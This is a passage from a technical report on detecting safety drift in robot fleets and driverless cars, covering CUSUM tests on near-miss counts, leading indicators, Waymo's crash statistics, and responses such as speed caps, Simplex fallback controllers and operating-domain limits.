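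The developer should therefore list the monitor's weights and threshold in the manifest, and retrain and recalibrate it whenever the policy changes. Podolinsky and colleagues trained their probe in 6.8 seconds and calibrated it in under 2 ms, and labelling cost about one cent per failed run. Collecting the runs takes much longer. If 2% of runs fail, a developer needs about 1,500 runs of the new policy to record 30 failures, and that is difficult to repeat every week. The developer can get new activations immediately by replaying old images through the new policy, but the labels may no longer be right because the recorded outcomes came from the old policy's actions.

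During a staged release, the first few robots can supply the missing runs. Until they have done enough runs, nobody knows the new monitor's false-alarm rate, and the developer should not rely on its alarms when deciding how fast those robots may move or how close they may come to people.

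## Detecting a slow change across a fleet

A doubling in the rate of near misses is hard to detect in one robot but much easier to detect across a fleet. Suppose a robot works ten hours a day and averages one near miss per 500 hours, or one every 50 days. If its rate doubles, it will average two every 50 days, but it has a 41% chance of having one or none in that time. A robot whose rate has not changed has a 26% chance of having two or more, so a 50-day count can't reliably distinguish the two robots. Across 200 such robots, the same doubling raises the 50-day count from about 200 to about 400, while chance typically moves it by only about 14.

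Pooling the counts works when the same cause affects many robots, such as an update, a batch of weak brakes or a cold winter. It is poor at finding a single bad robot. If one robot in the 200 becomes ten times worse, the fleet's rate rises by only 4.5%, so the checks on that robot are more likely than the pooled count to reveal the problem.

### Leading indicators

Injuries are usually too rare, even across a fleet, for their rate to reveal a slow change, so operators use leading indicators, which are frequent, mild events whose rate may indicate the risk of serious ones. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists several signs of a shrinking safety margin that can appear before a failure, including repeated replanning, tasks taking longer, frequent safety-filter activations and more human interventions. It also recommends logging near misses and unexpected stops.

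| Indicator | What a rise may mean | What else can change the count |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stops | People are coming closer to the robot | A busier aisle, or a muted scanner |
| Safety-filter activations | The policy is commanding more unsafe movements | A change to the filter's limits |
| Human interventions | Supervisors are seeing more behaviour they distrust | New, tired or overconfident supervisors |
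| Near misses | The robot is stopping later, or people are moving differently | A new definition, or less reporting |
| Repeated replanning | The scene no longer matches the policy's training | New stock, or a more cautious planner |
| Longer task times | The gripper is worn or the computer is slow | Heavier loads or longer routes |

Each indicator needs a definition that software can apply the same way every day. For a robot arm, a near miss could be any time a person was closer than the required separation while the arm was moving.

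UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, links such counts to the safety case through safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes each indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. For example, the claim might be that people rarely come too close to a moving arm, with a threshold of one near miss per 500 hours. If the rate exceeds the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to find out why. A rate below the threshold does not prove the claim, because the indicator may miss some violations.

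The standard requires evidence beyond lagging indicators such as injuries. It also requires the operator to link each indicator's data to the software or hardware configuration that produced it, and to consider whether the indicators need to change after an update. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* would add a response, a deadline and a named authority for each threshold, so that someone has to act when a threshold is crossed.

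### Checking that an indicator predicts harm

An operator can test whether an indicator such as near misses predicts injuries by comparing its rate at each site in one quarter with injuries per hour at the same site in the next. The indicator has to be measured first because people often report more near misses after an injury. The comparison also has to include sites where nobody was hurt, because near misses may have been just as common there.

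Few operators have enough injuries for this test. A fleet of 200 robots that together run 2,000 hours a day, with one injury per million hours, averages 0.73 injuries a year. Suppose the half of its sites with more near misses really has twice as many injuries as the other half over the same number of hours. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 70 injuries, which would take this fleet more than 90 years. Operators could pool their records, or test the indicator against a more common outcome, such as contact above a force limit. The second option works only if that outcome is a good guide to injury.

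Some evidence from road traffic supports using near misses as an indicator. *Proactive Road Safety Intervention in Australia* (2026) classifies risky driving by the g-forces recorded in connected vehicles. The same researchers had earlier found that clusters of these events in Sydney overlapped with official crash blackspots more than chance would explain. But these were ordinary cars, not robots, and busy junctions may have more near misses and more crashes because they have more traffic. The overlap also doesn't show that when near misses increase at one place, crashes there will increase later.

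An indicator of a robot's safety should share a cause with the harm it is meant to warn of. Counting protective stops may reveal that people are coming too close, but it is unlikely to reveal that a gripper has started to drop hot containers. Hopkins (2009) similarly discusses the Baker report on the oil company BP, which found that companies should not use indicators of personal safety, such as workers' injuries, to measure process safety, the prevention of disasters such as explosions. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, warns that a lost-time injury rate cannot reveal a developing process-safety problem. It adds that even leading metrics, which are meant to give early warning, do not predict the future.

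UL 4600 strongly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with what happened and recalibrating the indicators. Ratiu and colleagues propose extra monitors for this, called meta-SPIs. One raises an alarm when a serious loss occurs even though no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold. Another raises one when violations arrive faster than engineers can analyse them. The researchers have not yet tested these monitors, and the first can reveal a missing indicator only after the harm has occurred.

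### The CUSUM test for event counts

Once an operator has chosen an indicator, the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test can detect a lasting rise in its rate. *Sequential Detection of Regime Changes in Neural Data* (2018) describes its use on counts of nerve signals, and the same mathematics applies to near misses. Each day, the operator updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + n × ln(r₁/r₀) − h × (r₁ − r₀))

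Here n is the number of events that day, and h is the number of hours the fleet worked. The baseline rate per hour is r₀, and r₁ is the higher rate the operator wants to detect. The first term adds evidence for the higher rate with every event. The second subtracts the number of extra events expected at the higher rate, so a day with few events lowers the total.

In the illustrative fleet, one near miss per 500 hours is four a day, and double that rate is eight. Each near miss therefore adds ln 2, or 0.69, and each day subtracts 4. In the example below, the rate doubles on day 4.

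| Day | Near misses | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1.23 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | +0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.92 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | +2.24 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 7 | +0.85 | 3.09 |
| 6 | 8 | +1.55 | 4.64 |
| 7 | 6 | +0.16 | 4.79 |
| 8 | 10 | +2.93 | 7.73 |

With a threshold of 6.91, the alarm goes off on day 8. No single day's count would have been alarming, since even a fleet at its baseline rate has ten or more near misses on about one day in 120.

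*Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) attributes the floor at zero to Page, who devised the test. Without the floor, good days would offset later bad ones. At the baseline rate, the total would fall by about 1.23 a day, reaching about −123 after 100 days. If the rate then doubled, the total would take about 80 days to return to zero.

The false-alarm rate that the operator will tolerate determines the threshold. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower limit on the average time between false alarms. By that limit, a threshold of ln(1,000), or 6.91, gives an average of at least 1,000 days. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the waiting times roughly follow an exponential distribution, so even with an average of 1,000 days, there is about a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 100.

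The average delay before a true alarm is roughly the threshold divided by the total's average daily growth at the higher rate. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the general form of this result. It also reports that, if the rates before and after the change are known, no other test with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay. At eight near misses a day, the total grows by 8 × 0.69 − 4, or about 1.55 a day, so the delay is 6.91 / 1.55, or roughly 4.5 days. The table compares this delay with those for other daily counts at the same threshold.

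| What the operator counts | Expected per day at baseline | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses on 200 robots | 4 | 4.5 days |
| Near misses on one robot | 0.02 | 2.4 years |
| Injuries on 200 robots | 0.002 | 24 years |

By the time the injury count triggered an alarm, the robots would have hurt about 36 people, 18 more than at the baseline rate. Counting near misses would trigger an alarm about 2,000 times faster because they are 2,000 times more common than injuries, but that alarm is useful only if near misses and injuries rise together.

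Raising the threshold slows detection only slightly when events are common. A threshold of 9.21 keeps false alarms at least 10,000 days apart on average and delays detection of the doubling by a day and a half.

A gradual rise is harder to detect. With the test set for a doubling, the total does not tend to grow until the rate is 44% above the baseline. If near misses increased by 2% a month, reaching that rate would take about a year and a half. With r₁ set only 25% above the baseline, the total tends to grow once the rate is 12% above it, which the same fleet would reach in about six months, but the test then takes about two months to detect a sudden 25% rise. An operator can run both versions at once and accept more false alarms. As with stopping times, both should use the baseline recorded at acceptance.

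The false-alarm calculation also assumes that events are independent. If one blocked aisle triggers ten stops in an hour, those stops add 6.93 to the total, as much as ten unrelated events. The operator should count such a cluster as one event.

### How counts can mislead

A change in exposure can look like a change in safety. If the fleet grows from 200 to 300 robots and the operator keeps subtracting 4 a day, a normal count of six near misses a day will probably cause a false alarm within a few weeks. Using the actual hours in the formula corrects this, but it does not account for harder work, such as a move from an empty warehouse to a crowded hospital corridor. For that, the operator can use a measure such as near misses per 1,000 encounters with people, or set a separate baseline for each kind of site.

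A fleet-wide average can hide a change at a single site. If the 200 robots are spread evenly over 20 sites and the near-miss rate triples at one of them, the fleet's rate rises by only 10%, well below the 44% at which the total starts to grow. A separate test at that site would detect the change in about 32 days, but 20 such tests could together raise a false alarm every 50 days. Raising each test's threshold to 9.90 restores the average of 1,000 days between false alarms for all 20 tests combined, but increases the detection time to about 46 days.

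A fleet can suddenly look safer because the rules for logging crashes have changed. Until June 2025, NHTSA required driverless-car companies to report any crash with property damage. Under the new rules, they need not report an injury-free crash with $1,000 of damage or less unless it involved a single vehicle or their car struck another vehicle or object (Waymo, 2025). If someone lightly bumps a waiting Waymo car from behind, the crash may therefore go unreported, but Waymo must still report a similar bump that its own car causes. Waymo stopped comparing its minor-crash rate with that of human drivers because no human data set follows the same rule. It does not expect the change to affect its counts of injuries or airbag deployments.

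A robot update can cause the same problem if, for example, the new software records a stop and a failed restart as one event and the old software recorded them as two. Engineers can run recordings from before the update through both versions of the logging software and compare the counts. If the counts differ, they need a new baseline or a way to convert between the old and new counts, and they should keep the old recordings in case the conversion is wrong.

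Under-reporting affects any indicator that relies on people's reports. If workers report half of all near misses, and then only a quarter after a manager blames someone for one, the true rate can double without changing the reported count. Bonuses for low counts also discourage reporting. An operator can check for under-reporting by reviewing a random sample of recordings each month and calculating what share of the near misses in them workers reported.

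Fewer interventions can also be a bad sign. A supervisor who has grown used to a robot may let it continue when they would once have stopped it. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that monotony can lead to attention fatigue in drivers who supervise partly automated cars, and that many of them trust the technology too much. The operator should therefore compare interventions with a count that does not depend on the supervisor, such as near misses measured by the robot's sensors. If interventions halve while near misses stay level, the supervisors' behavior has probably changed more than the robot's.

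The usual test detects only rises, so the operator needs a second test for falls, with r₁ set below the baseline. If an indicator normally occurs four times a day, the second test would detect a halving of that rate in about 11 days at the same threshold. A fall might reflect a real improvement, a muted scanner or a lost data connection.

### Comparing software versions and sites

After an update, the operator will want to know whether the new version has more near misses than the old one. Comparing their overall rates can be misleading if the two versions work at different sites. In the following illustrative figures, the new version's near-miss rate is 25% higher at both easy and hard sites, but its overall rate is lower because it has worked mainly at easy ones.

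| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sites | 80 near misses in 80,000 hours (1.0 per 1,000) | 120 in 96,000 hours (1.25 per 1,000) |
| Hard sites | 80 in 20,000 hours (4.0 per 1,000) | 20 in 4,000 hours (5.0 per 1,000) |
| All sites | 160 in 100,000 hours (1.6 per 1,000) | 140 in 100,000 hours (1.4 per 1,000) |

The operator can correct this by applying the new version's rates to the old version's hours. Over 80,000 hours at easy sites and 20,000 at hard ones, the new version would have had 200 near misses instead of 160. The correction is only as accurate as the site categories, and the new version's rate at hard sites is based on only 20 events.

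A staged release allows a better comparison. If the operator randomly chooses which robots at each site receive the update, both versions face the same people, weather and workload on the same days. If near misses rise equally in both groups, the cause is probably something they share. If the rate rises from 4 to 6 per 1,000 hours on the old version and from 4 to 8 on the new one, the update probably accounts for about half of the new version's increase. This comparison is impossible once every robot has the update, so there is reason to leave some robots on the old version for a while if it has no known hazard.

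Comparing sites can also narrow down a cause. A rise in events at every site on the day of an update points to the software, while a rise at one site under several software versions points to the layout, the maintenance or the people there. The log for each event therefore needs to include the software version, hardware configuration, site and task.

### What Waymo's crash data can show

Waymo publishes its crash rates and driverless mileage by city. It produces these figures itself, using crash reports it must send to NHTSA and mileage it discloses voluntarily. Waymo reported a total of 170.7 million driverless miles in four cities by the end of 2025, and 271.3 million in five cities by the end of June 2026.

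These are running totals, which dilute any recent change. The overall rate of crashes with a reported injury fell only from 0.71 to 0.67 per million miles between the two releases. Subtracting one release from the other gives approximate rates for the first half of 2026 in the four cities that appear in both.

| Crashes per million miles | Injury, to end of 2025 | Injury, first half of 2026 | Airbag, to end of 2025 | Airbag, first half of 2026 |
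|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| San Francisco | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Austin | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| All four | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The injury rate fell by about 18%, while the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle rose by about 16%. Chance could explain both changes, because the half-year contained only about 54 injury crashes and 30 airbag crashes. The subtraction also counts an old crash as new if Waymo has since reclassified it. Waymo has revised its records before. In October 2024 it widened its definition of an injury crash, and the following January it corrected eight cases that one of its files had listed as free of injury.

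The mix of cities also changed. Los Angeles, which had the highest injury rate, accounted for 22% of the miles through the end of 2025 and 32% in the next six months. Even if every city had kept its earlier rate, the new mix would have raised the combined injury rate to about 0.75. In San Francisco, part of the fall may come from driving on easier streets. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for where its cars drive, and the benchmark there fell from 7.47 to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. An update to the underlying human data could also have lowered the benchmark.

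Serious injuries are even less useful for detecting change. The published reductions imply three crashes with a serious or fatal injury by December 2025, and still three in Waymo's figures to March and June 2026. The rounded rate fell from 0.02 to 0.01 because the cars had driven further. Waymo identifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it obtains the report, so the latest count could still rise.

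The same figures show why a ratio of mild to serious events for one kind of driver may not apply to another. The human benchmark has about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes, while Waymo has one for every 61. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would predict about ten serious crashes, but Waymo had three. Three crashes are too few to estimate Waymo's own ratio with any precision.

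At its mileage in early 2026, Waymo could use CUSUM to detect a doubling of its injury-crash rate in about seven weeks. Detecting a doubling of its serious-crash rate would take about five and a half years. Outsiders have to wait longer because Waymo publishes the data in batches. For example, Waymo (2026) did not announce the figures to the end of March until 24 June. The published rates are not broken down by software version, and they count crashes regardless of fault. About half of the injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, so a change in how other people drive could affect the rate as much as an update.

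*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, is an independent analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged that a person would probably have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

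Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than its benchmark. The two results cover different years and kinds of crash, so they do not contradict each other, but they show how much a comparison depends on what the analyst counts. Teoh and colleagues did their analysis independently, but Waymo supplied both the crash reports and the mileage. Other driverless-car companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS concludes that the present reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

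Crash data also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash. Waymo knew of no collisions from its school-bus fault, so even perfect crash records would not have revealed it. A count of illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses could have, if somebody had thought to define that measure beforehand.

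## Choosing which capability to reduce and switching to the reduced mode

When a test or an alarm shows that a robot's safety margin has shrunk, repairing the robot may take weeks, but the owner can usually reduce its capabilities within minutes. The reduction has to address whatever went wrong. Slowing an arm helps if its brakes are weak, but not if its policy makes it pick up the wrong container.

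### The range of reductions

The table lists the options roughly in order of how much of its work the robot can still do, from most to least. The times are rough estimates for a robot whose developer prepared the option in advance.

| Reduction | Hazard it addresses | Drift it cannot address | Time to take effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed or force | Late stops and hard contact | A policy that chooses the wrong action | Under a second | Slower work |
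| Wider distance | People reaching a moving robot | A detector that misses people | Minutes, plus a test of the new field | Floor space and more stops |
| Fewer places or weather conditions | Situations known to cause trouble | Faults present everywhere, such as weak brakes | Minutes to hours | Lost routes and working hours |
| Fewer tasks | Errors in one skill | Faults that all tasks share, such as delay | Minutes | People take over the task |
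| More human supervision | Slow, visible mistakes | Anything faster than the supervisor | Hours to weeks | Wages |
| Rollback | Faults that came with an update | Wear and changed surroundings | Minutes to hours | Lost repairs and skills |
| Fallback controller | Unsafe commands from the main policy | Weak brakes and faulty shared sensors | Under a second | The task usually stops |
| Removal from service | Anything the robot could do while working | Harm caused by its absence | Minutes, once it is in a safe position | All of its work |

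The order is only approximate, because a fallback controller that takes over for two seconds a day limits the robot much less than a speed cap that applies all day.

A lower speed reduces both stopping distance and contact force. In the earlier contact example, worn padding raised the force at 0.5 m/s from 150 to 212 N. Force is proportional to speed in that model, so a speed cap of 0.42 m/s brings the force just below the 180 N limit, and a cap of 0.35 m/s restores the original 150 N.

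The same cap could make a learned policy fail, as lasting changes in timing did in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. If an engineer applies the cap by shrinking every movement, the arm will lag behind where it would have been in training. The engineer therefore has to test the robot with the cap in place, as they would after an update.

Restricting where a robot works sacrifices little work if most of the trouble comes from a few places. In the earlier comparison of software versions, hard sites accounted for 20% of the old version's hours but half of its near misses. Withdrawing the robots from those sites would halve the near misses and reduce the work done by a fifth. It would not help a robot with weak brakes, because they would be just as weak at the easy sites.

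Human supervisors react too slowly to prevent most contact between robots and people. In the two seconds a remote supervisor might need to react, a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot arm moving toward them at 1.0 m/s get 5.2 m closer. Supervisors are more useful for decisions that leave time to think, such as whether a car should enter a road with confusing signs.

### Calculating a speed cap

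In the illustrative cell from the first section, an update lengthened the reaction time from 0.10 to 0.20 s, which left a margin of −0.15 m. A speed cap can restore the margin without changing the software. The brakes still slow the arm at the same rate, so its stopping time is 0.30v seconds and its stopping distance 0.15v² metres, where v is its speed in metres per second. The required separation is then

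S = 1.6 × (0.20 + 0.30v) + 0.20v + 0.15v² + 0.20 = 0.52 + 0.68v + 0.15v²

| Speed limit, m/s | Required separation, m | Margin at 1.20 m, m | Increase in travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (no cap) | 1.35 | −0.15 | None |
| 0.84 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 19% |
| 0.72 | 1.09 | 0.11 | 39% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 100% |

A cap of 0.84 m/s only just meets the requirement, so any further wear would make the margin negative again. A cap of 0.72 m/s restores the margin recorded at acceptance. Each cap lengthens only the time the arm spends moving at full speed. If that is half of each cycle and the arm spends the rest gripping and waiting, the 0.84 m/s cap lengthens the cycle by about 10% and the 0.72 m/s cap by about 19%.

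Moving the boundary out by 0.26 m, to 1.46 m, would also restore the original margin. Along a 4 m front, that takes up about one square metre of floor. The change adds no travel time when the area is empty, but people will trigger more stops if their usual route crosses the added strip.

No speed cap can reduce the required separation below 0.52 m, because the person keeps walking during the reaction time and the allowances stay the same. If a shelf hides people until they are 0.50 m away, the separation is too small at any arm speed, but moving the shelf can fix this.

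The owner could also apply the cap only when someone is near. The arm takes 0.20 s to react and 0.08 s to brake from 1.0 to 0.72 m/s. The gap between the person and the arm shrinks by about 0.73 m in that time, so the slowing has to begin when the person is about 1.93 m away. If a tenth of the arm's travel takes place with someone inside that distance, total travel time rises by about 4% instead of 39%. This works only if the detector picks up the person, so the cap should apply all the time when the detector's reliability is in doubt.

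### Matching the limit to the cause

The right speed cap depends on the cause. If the reaction time were still 0.10 s but the brakes were 20% weaker, a cap of 0.95 m/s would reduce the required separation to 1.20 m. If a technician sets that cap because they assume the brakes are weak, but the real cause is the extra delay, the required separation is 1.30 m and the margin is still −0.10 m. The owner may then wrongly believe that the slower robot is safe.

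Before choosing a limit, the owner should therefore trace how the cause leads to harm and find a step that the limit would interrupt. Several of the causes described earlier have a fairly clear match:

- For weak brakes, lower the speed or widen the distance, and repeat the stop test often because the brakes may continue to wear.
- For an overheated computer, lower the speed until the measured reaction time is back within its limit, or shorten the robot's working periods.
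- For a tilted camera, use a scanner that stops the arm directly and suspend tasks that rely on the camera.
- For a faulty update, roll back if the old version suits the robot's current hardware and surroundings.
- For one unreliable skill, withdraw that skill and every longer task that includes it.
- For people who come closer than before, widen the distance and move their route.

After imposing the limit, the owner should repeat the measurement that revealed the problem. If a stop test showed that the arm travelled too far, the same test at the capped speed shows whether the cap is low enough. A limit on tasks or places is harder to check because its effect appears only in event counts, which may take weeks to accumulate.

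### When the cause is unknown

An owner who does not know the cause can limit something that matters whatever the cause, usually speed or closeness to people. The limit should cover the worst credible combination of faults. If the illustrative arm might have both the extra delay and brakes 20% weaker, its required separation is 0.52 + 0.80v + 0.19v² metres. The 0.72 m/s cap that restored the full margin for the delay alone would still just be enough for both faults, because the required separation at that speed is 1.19 m.

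A speed cap does not address every possible cause. If the policy may have begun to misjudge which containers are hot, the owner should withdraw that task, or the whole robot if nobody can tell which tasks are affected. This removes more capability than a limit matched to a known cause, so the owner has good reason to continue the diagnosis while the restriction is in force.

On a large fleet, a second reduction can help find the cause. Suppose near misses across 200 robots have doubled from four to eight a day, and the operator has capped every robot's speed and then rolls back a software update on a randomly chosen half. If the update caused the rise, ten days would produce about 40 near misses on the updated robots and 20 on the rolled-back ones, a difference that chance would rarely cause. If the speed cap prevented some near misses, both counts would be lower and the test would take longer.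 If the two halves have about the same number of near misses, wear or a change in people's behaviour becomes a more likely cause.

### Switching to a fallback controller

Some reductions have to happen faster than a person can decide. In 2001, Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, a general method for this. It pairs a main controller with a simpler fallback controller that has been verified. When a monitor detects that the main controller is about to take the robot into an unsafe state, a switch gives control to the fallback. Because safety depends on the fallback, the monitor and the switch, the main controller can be a neural network that nobody can fully analyse.

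The robot must switch to its fallback controller while the fallback can still succeed. If an arm is moving at speed v towards a fixed obstacle and its fallback controller brakes at a constant deceleration a, the arm stops in a distance of v²/(2a). With a perfect, instant monitor, the robot could therefore delay switching until the arm was that far from the obstacle.

Real monitors are slower and less accurate. Let τ be the longest time from one distance measurement to the start of braking, including the wait for the next measurement, and let ε be the largest amount by which the monitor can overestimate the distance. If the measured distance is d, the true distance is at least d − ε. The arm covers another vτ before it begins to brake, which leaves at least d − ε − vτ. This has to be no less than v²/(2a), so the switch must act by the time the measured distance falls to

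d = v²/(2a) + vτ + ε

A late monitor increases the second term and a noisy one increases the third. Both force an earlier switch.

The main policy may also speed up during the delay. If it can accelerate at a rate b, the arm is moving at v + bτ when braking begins and has covered an extra bτ²/2. The switching distance becomes

d = (v + bτ)²/(2a) + vτ + bτ²/2 + ε

The table applies these formulas to the illustrative arm at 1.0 m/s with its original brakes, which slow it by 3.33 m/s each second.

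| Monitor | Switching distance, m |
|---|---|
| Instant and exact | 0.15 |
| 0.10 s delay, 3 cm error | 0.28 |
| 0.40 s delay, 3 cm error | 0.58 |
| 0.40 s delay, 3 cm error, and a policy that accelerates at 2 m/s² | 1.08 |

VLA-TuG, the failure detector described earlier, produces a score every 0.40 s. With that delay, a switch that relied on such a detector would have to take over while the arm was still more than half a metre from the obstacle, or more than a metre if the policy could accelerate. A fixed speed limit enforced below the policy prevents that acceleration. A cap of 0.72 m/s reduces the switching distance to 0.40 m, so a speed cap and a fallback controller can work well together.

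Noise also causes unnecessary switches. Suppose the threshold is 0.28 m, the arm is working safely at 0.30 m, and the distance readings have a standard deviation of 2 cm. Each reading then has about a 16% chance of falling below the threshold. With 20 independent readings a second, an unnecessary switch within one second is almost certain. Averaging several readings reduces the noise but adds delay. If the standard deviation is 5 cm and the designer allows three standard deviations for error, averaging two readings taken 0.05 s apart cuts the allowance from 15 to about 11 cm. But the average is 0.025 s older than the latest reading, which adds back 2.5 cm at 1.0 m/s, more than half of the reduction. With four readings, the delay cancels the entire reduction.

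The robot should switch back to the main controller at a larger distance than the one at which it switches to the fallback, or it may alternate rapidly between the two. Whether it should switch back without a person's approval depends on why it switched to the fallback.

Simplex protects against drift in the main policy, but not against drift in parts that the fallback also uses. If the brakes weaken, a switch set for the original brakes acts too late. The same problem occurs if the switch relies on distance readings from a dirty sensor. The baseline record should therefore include the assumptions behind the switching distance, with their own limits and tests.

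A humanoid has to stay upright as it stops, so when it should switch to the fallback depends on its speed, load and stride position rather than on a single distance. The designer has to find by testing which combinations of these still let the fallback bring the robot to a stable position, and repeat the tests when the balancing policy changes.

### Limits on the operating domain while the robot runs

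A robot can also narrow its operating domain as its surroundings or its own condition change. In 2018, Colwell and colleagues proposed restricted operational domains as a way for automated vehicles to do this. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes the design, in which health monitors report the state of the vehicle's parts to a manager program that works out the current restrictions. Another monitor checks whether the vehicle is operating within them, and a supervisor program selects the mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

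For example, a restriction could set a car's speed by how far its sensors can detect a stationary obstacle. If R is that distance, the car has to satisfy

vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ R

A car that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within a detection distance of 100 m if it is travelling at no more than about 26 m/s (95 km/h). If fog or a dirty lens cuts that distance to 40 m, the speed limit falls to 16 m/s (58 km/h). The car can stay in service at the lower speed, although on a fast road it may have to leave at the next exit.

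The 2020 survey also argues that an automated vehicle should have a separate fallback layer and be able to adapt its decisions to its remaining capabilities. For instance, a car with a weak front sensor could choose slower roads before it ever needed an emergency stop.

Learned policies make the boundaries harder to define. An engineer can derive a braking limit from physics, but not the amount of glare at which a neural network starts to interpret a scene incorrectly. Recent work addresses parts of this problem. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives operating conditions from data, and *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) uses the operating domain to improve uncertainty estimates while the system runs.

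The boundaries may also change with each new version of a policy. A program that restricts the robot when its camera moves would suit π0.5, but with the older π0 it would restrict the robot with little benefit and miss the calibration errors that affect π0 most.

Waymo combines automatic restrictions with ones that its staff choose. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (August 2026) describes a domain that includes freeways, all speed limits and all rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the roads. The software tends to drive more slowly in thicker fog or heavier rain. If a car meets conditions outside its current limits, the software should be able to bring it to a minimal risk condition, such as stopped at the roadside. Waymo can also change the limits for some or all cars by time of day, road feature, weather or area.

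The approved domain is the outer boundary, and the limits in force on a given day may be much narrower. The descriptions had not changed since March 2025, apart from the service area, although in April 2026 Waymo had begun to exclude some roads and weather because of flooding. Someone judging whether the cars are safe today needs to know the current limits as well as the approved domain.

### An avoidance layer as an alternative to removing a task

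If a robot keeps hitting obstacles during one task, the owner could withdraw the task or add a layer that steers around the obstacles. *VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds such a layer to VLA models without retraining them. The VLA model plans a short sequence of movements, which the layer treats as a path to follow instead of a list of commands. At each control step, a small second network receives that path, the arm's position, and the position and size of nearby obstacles. It chooses the arm's next movement and can go round an obstacle or wait for it to pass.

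The researchers trained this network by trial and error in simulation. It first learned to follow the VLA model's path, then to avoid fixed obstacles, and finally to avoid moving ones. They rewarded it for staying near the path but not for reaching each point at a set time, so that it could wait without a penalty. A "teacher" version also received information such as the target object's position, which helped it learn to recover after a detour. They then trained the final version, which did not receive that information, to imitate the teacher.

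They compared the layer with two other remedies in three simulated tasks, each with fixed or moving obstacles. The first was retraining the VLA model on demonstrations of obstacle avoidance. The second was VLSA, a safety filter based on a control barrier function, which limits the arm's speed towards an obstacle according to the remaining clearance. For example, a filter might permit an approach speed of twice the clearance per second, or 0.60 m/s at 0.30 m and 0.10 m/s at 0.05 m. The table gives averages over the six combinations of task and obstacle type, with 3,200 attempts at each.

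| Simulated result with obstacles | Success without a collision | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6% | 74% |
| Retrained on avoidance | 17% | 46% |
| VLSA, protecting the end of the arm | 24% | 29% |
| VLA-Stem | 53% | 21% |

The filter's main weakness was disrupting the task. In one task with fixed obstacles, a version of VLSA that protected the whole arm had collisions in slightly fewer runs than VLA-Stem (22.5% against 23.2%) but succeeded in far fewer (15% against 52%). Zou and colleagues found that small corrections near the object often spoiled the grasp. In some runs with moving obstacles, the robot avoided a collision only because it had failed the task before its arm reached the obstacle.

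Tests on a real UR7e arm covered two tasks, each with fixed and with moving obstacles. Across these four combinations, the layer reduced collisions from 73–100% of runs to 20–40%, and raised the success rate from 0–20% to 47–60%. In tests without added obstacles, the arm succeeded as often with the layer as without it. Each combination had only 15 trials, so even the best result, three collisions in 15 trials, is compatible with a true collision rate from about 4% to 48%.

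Removing the task would prevent all of these collisions, but none of the work would get done. With the layer, the arm still had at best one collision for every three successes. That rate might be acceptable if the arm only nudged soft packaging at low speed, but it is far too high if the obstacle could be a person. An owner could use the layer behind a fence, or together with a separate function that stops the arm when someone approaches.

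The layer also depends on accurate obstacle positions. In simulation it received the true positions, and on the real arm an extra camera located obstacles by printed markers, which a worker's hand would not have. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to combine the layer with reliable visual perception or to limit contact force. Because the layer is a learned network, it would need much stronger evidence to serve as the verified fallback in a Simplex design.

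### Waymo's flood limits

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected the water and slowed the car but did not stop it. The flood swept the car away, and nobody was hurt, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. This automatic reduction was the wrong kind, because driving slowly shortens a car's stopping distance but does not prevent deep water from carrying the car off.

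Waymo's staff imposed stronger limits the same day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted in May, describes them as weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. The limits excluded times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo applied them to all 3,791 affected vehicles, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. According to TTNews, the company also suspended its San Antonio service and later resumed driving there without customers before restarting rides.

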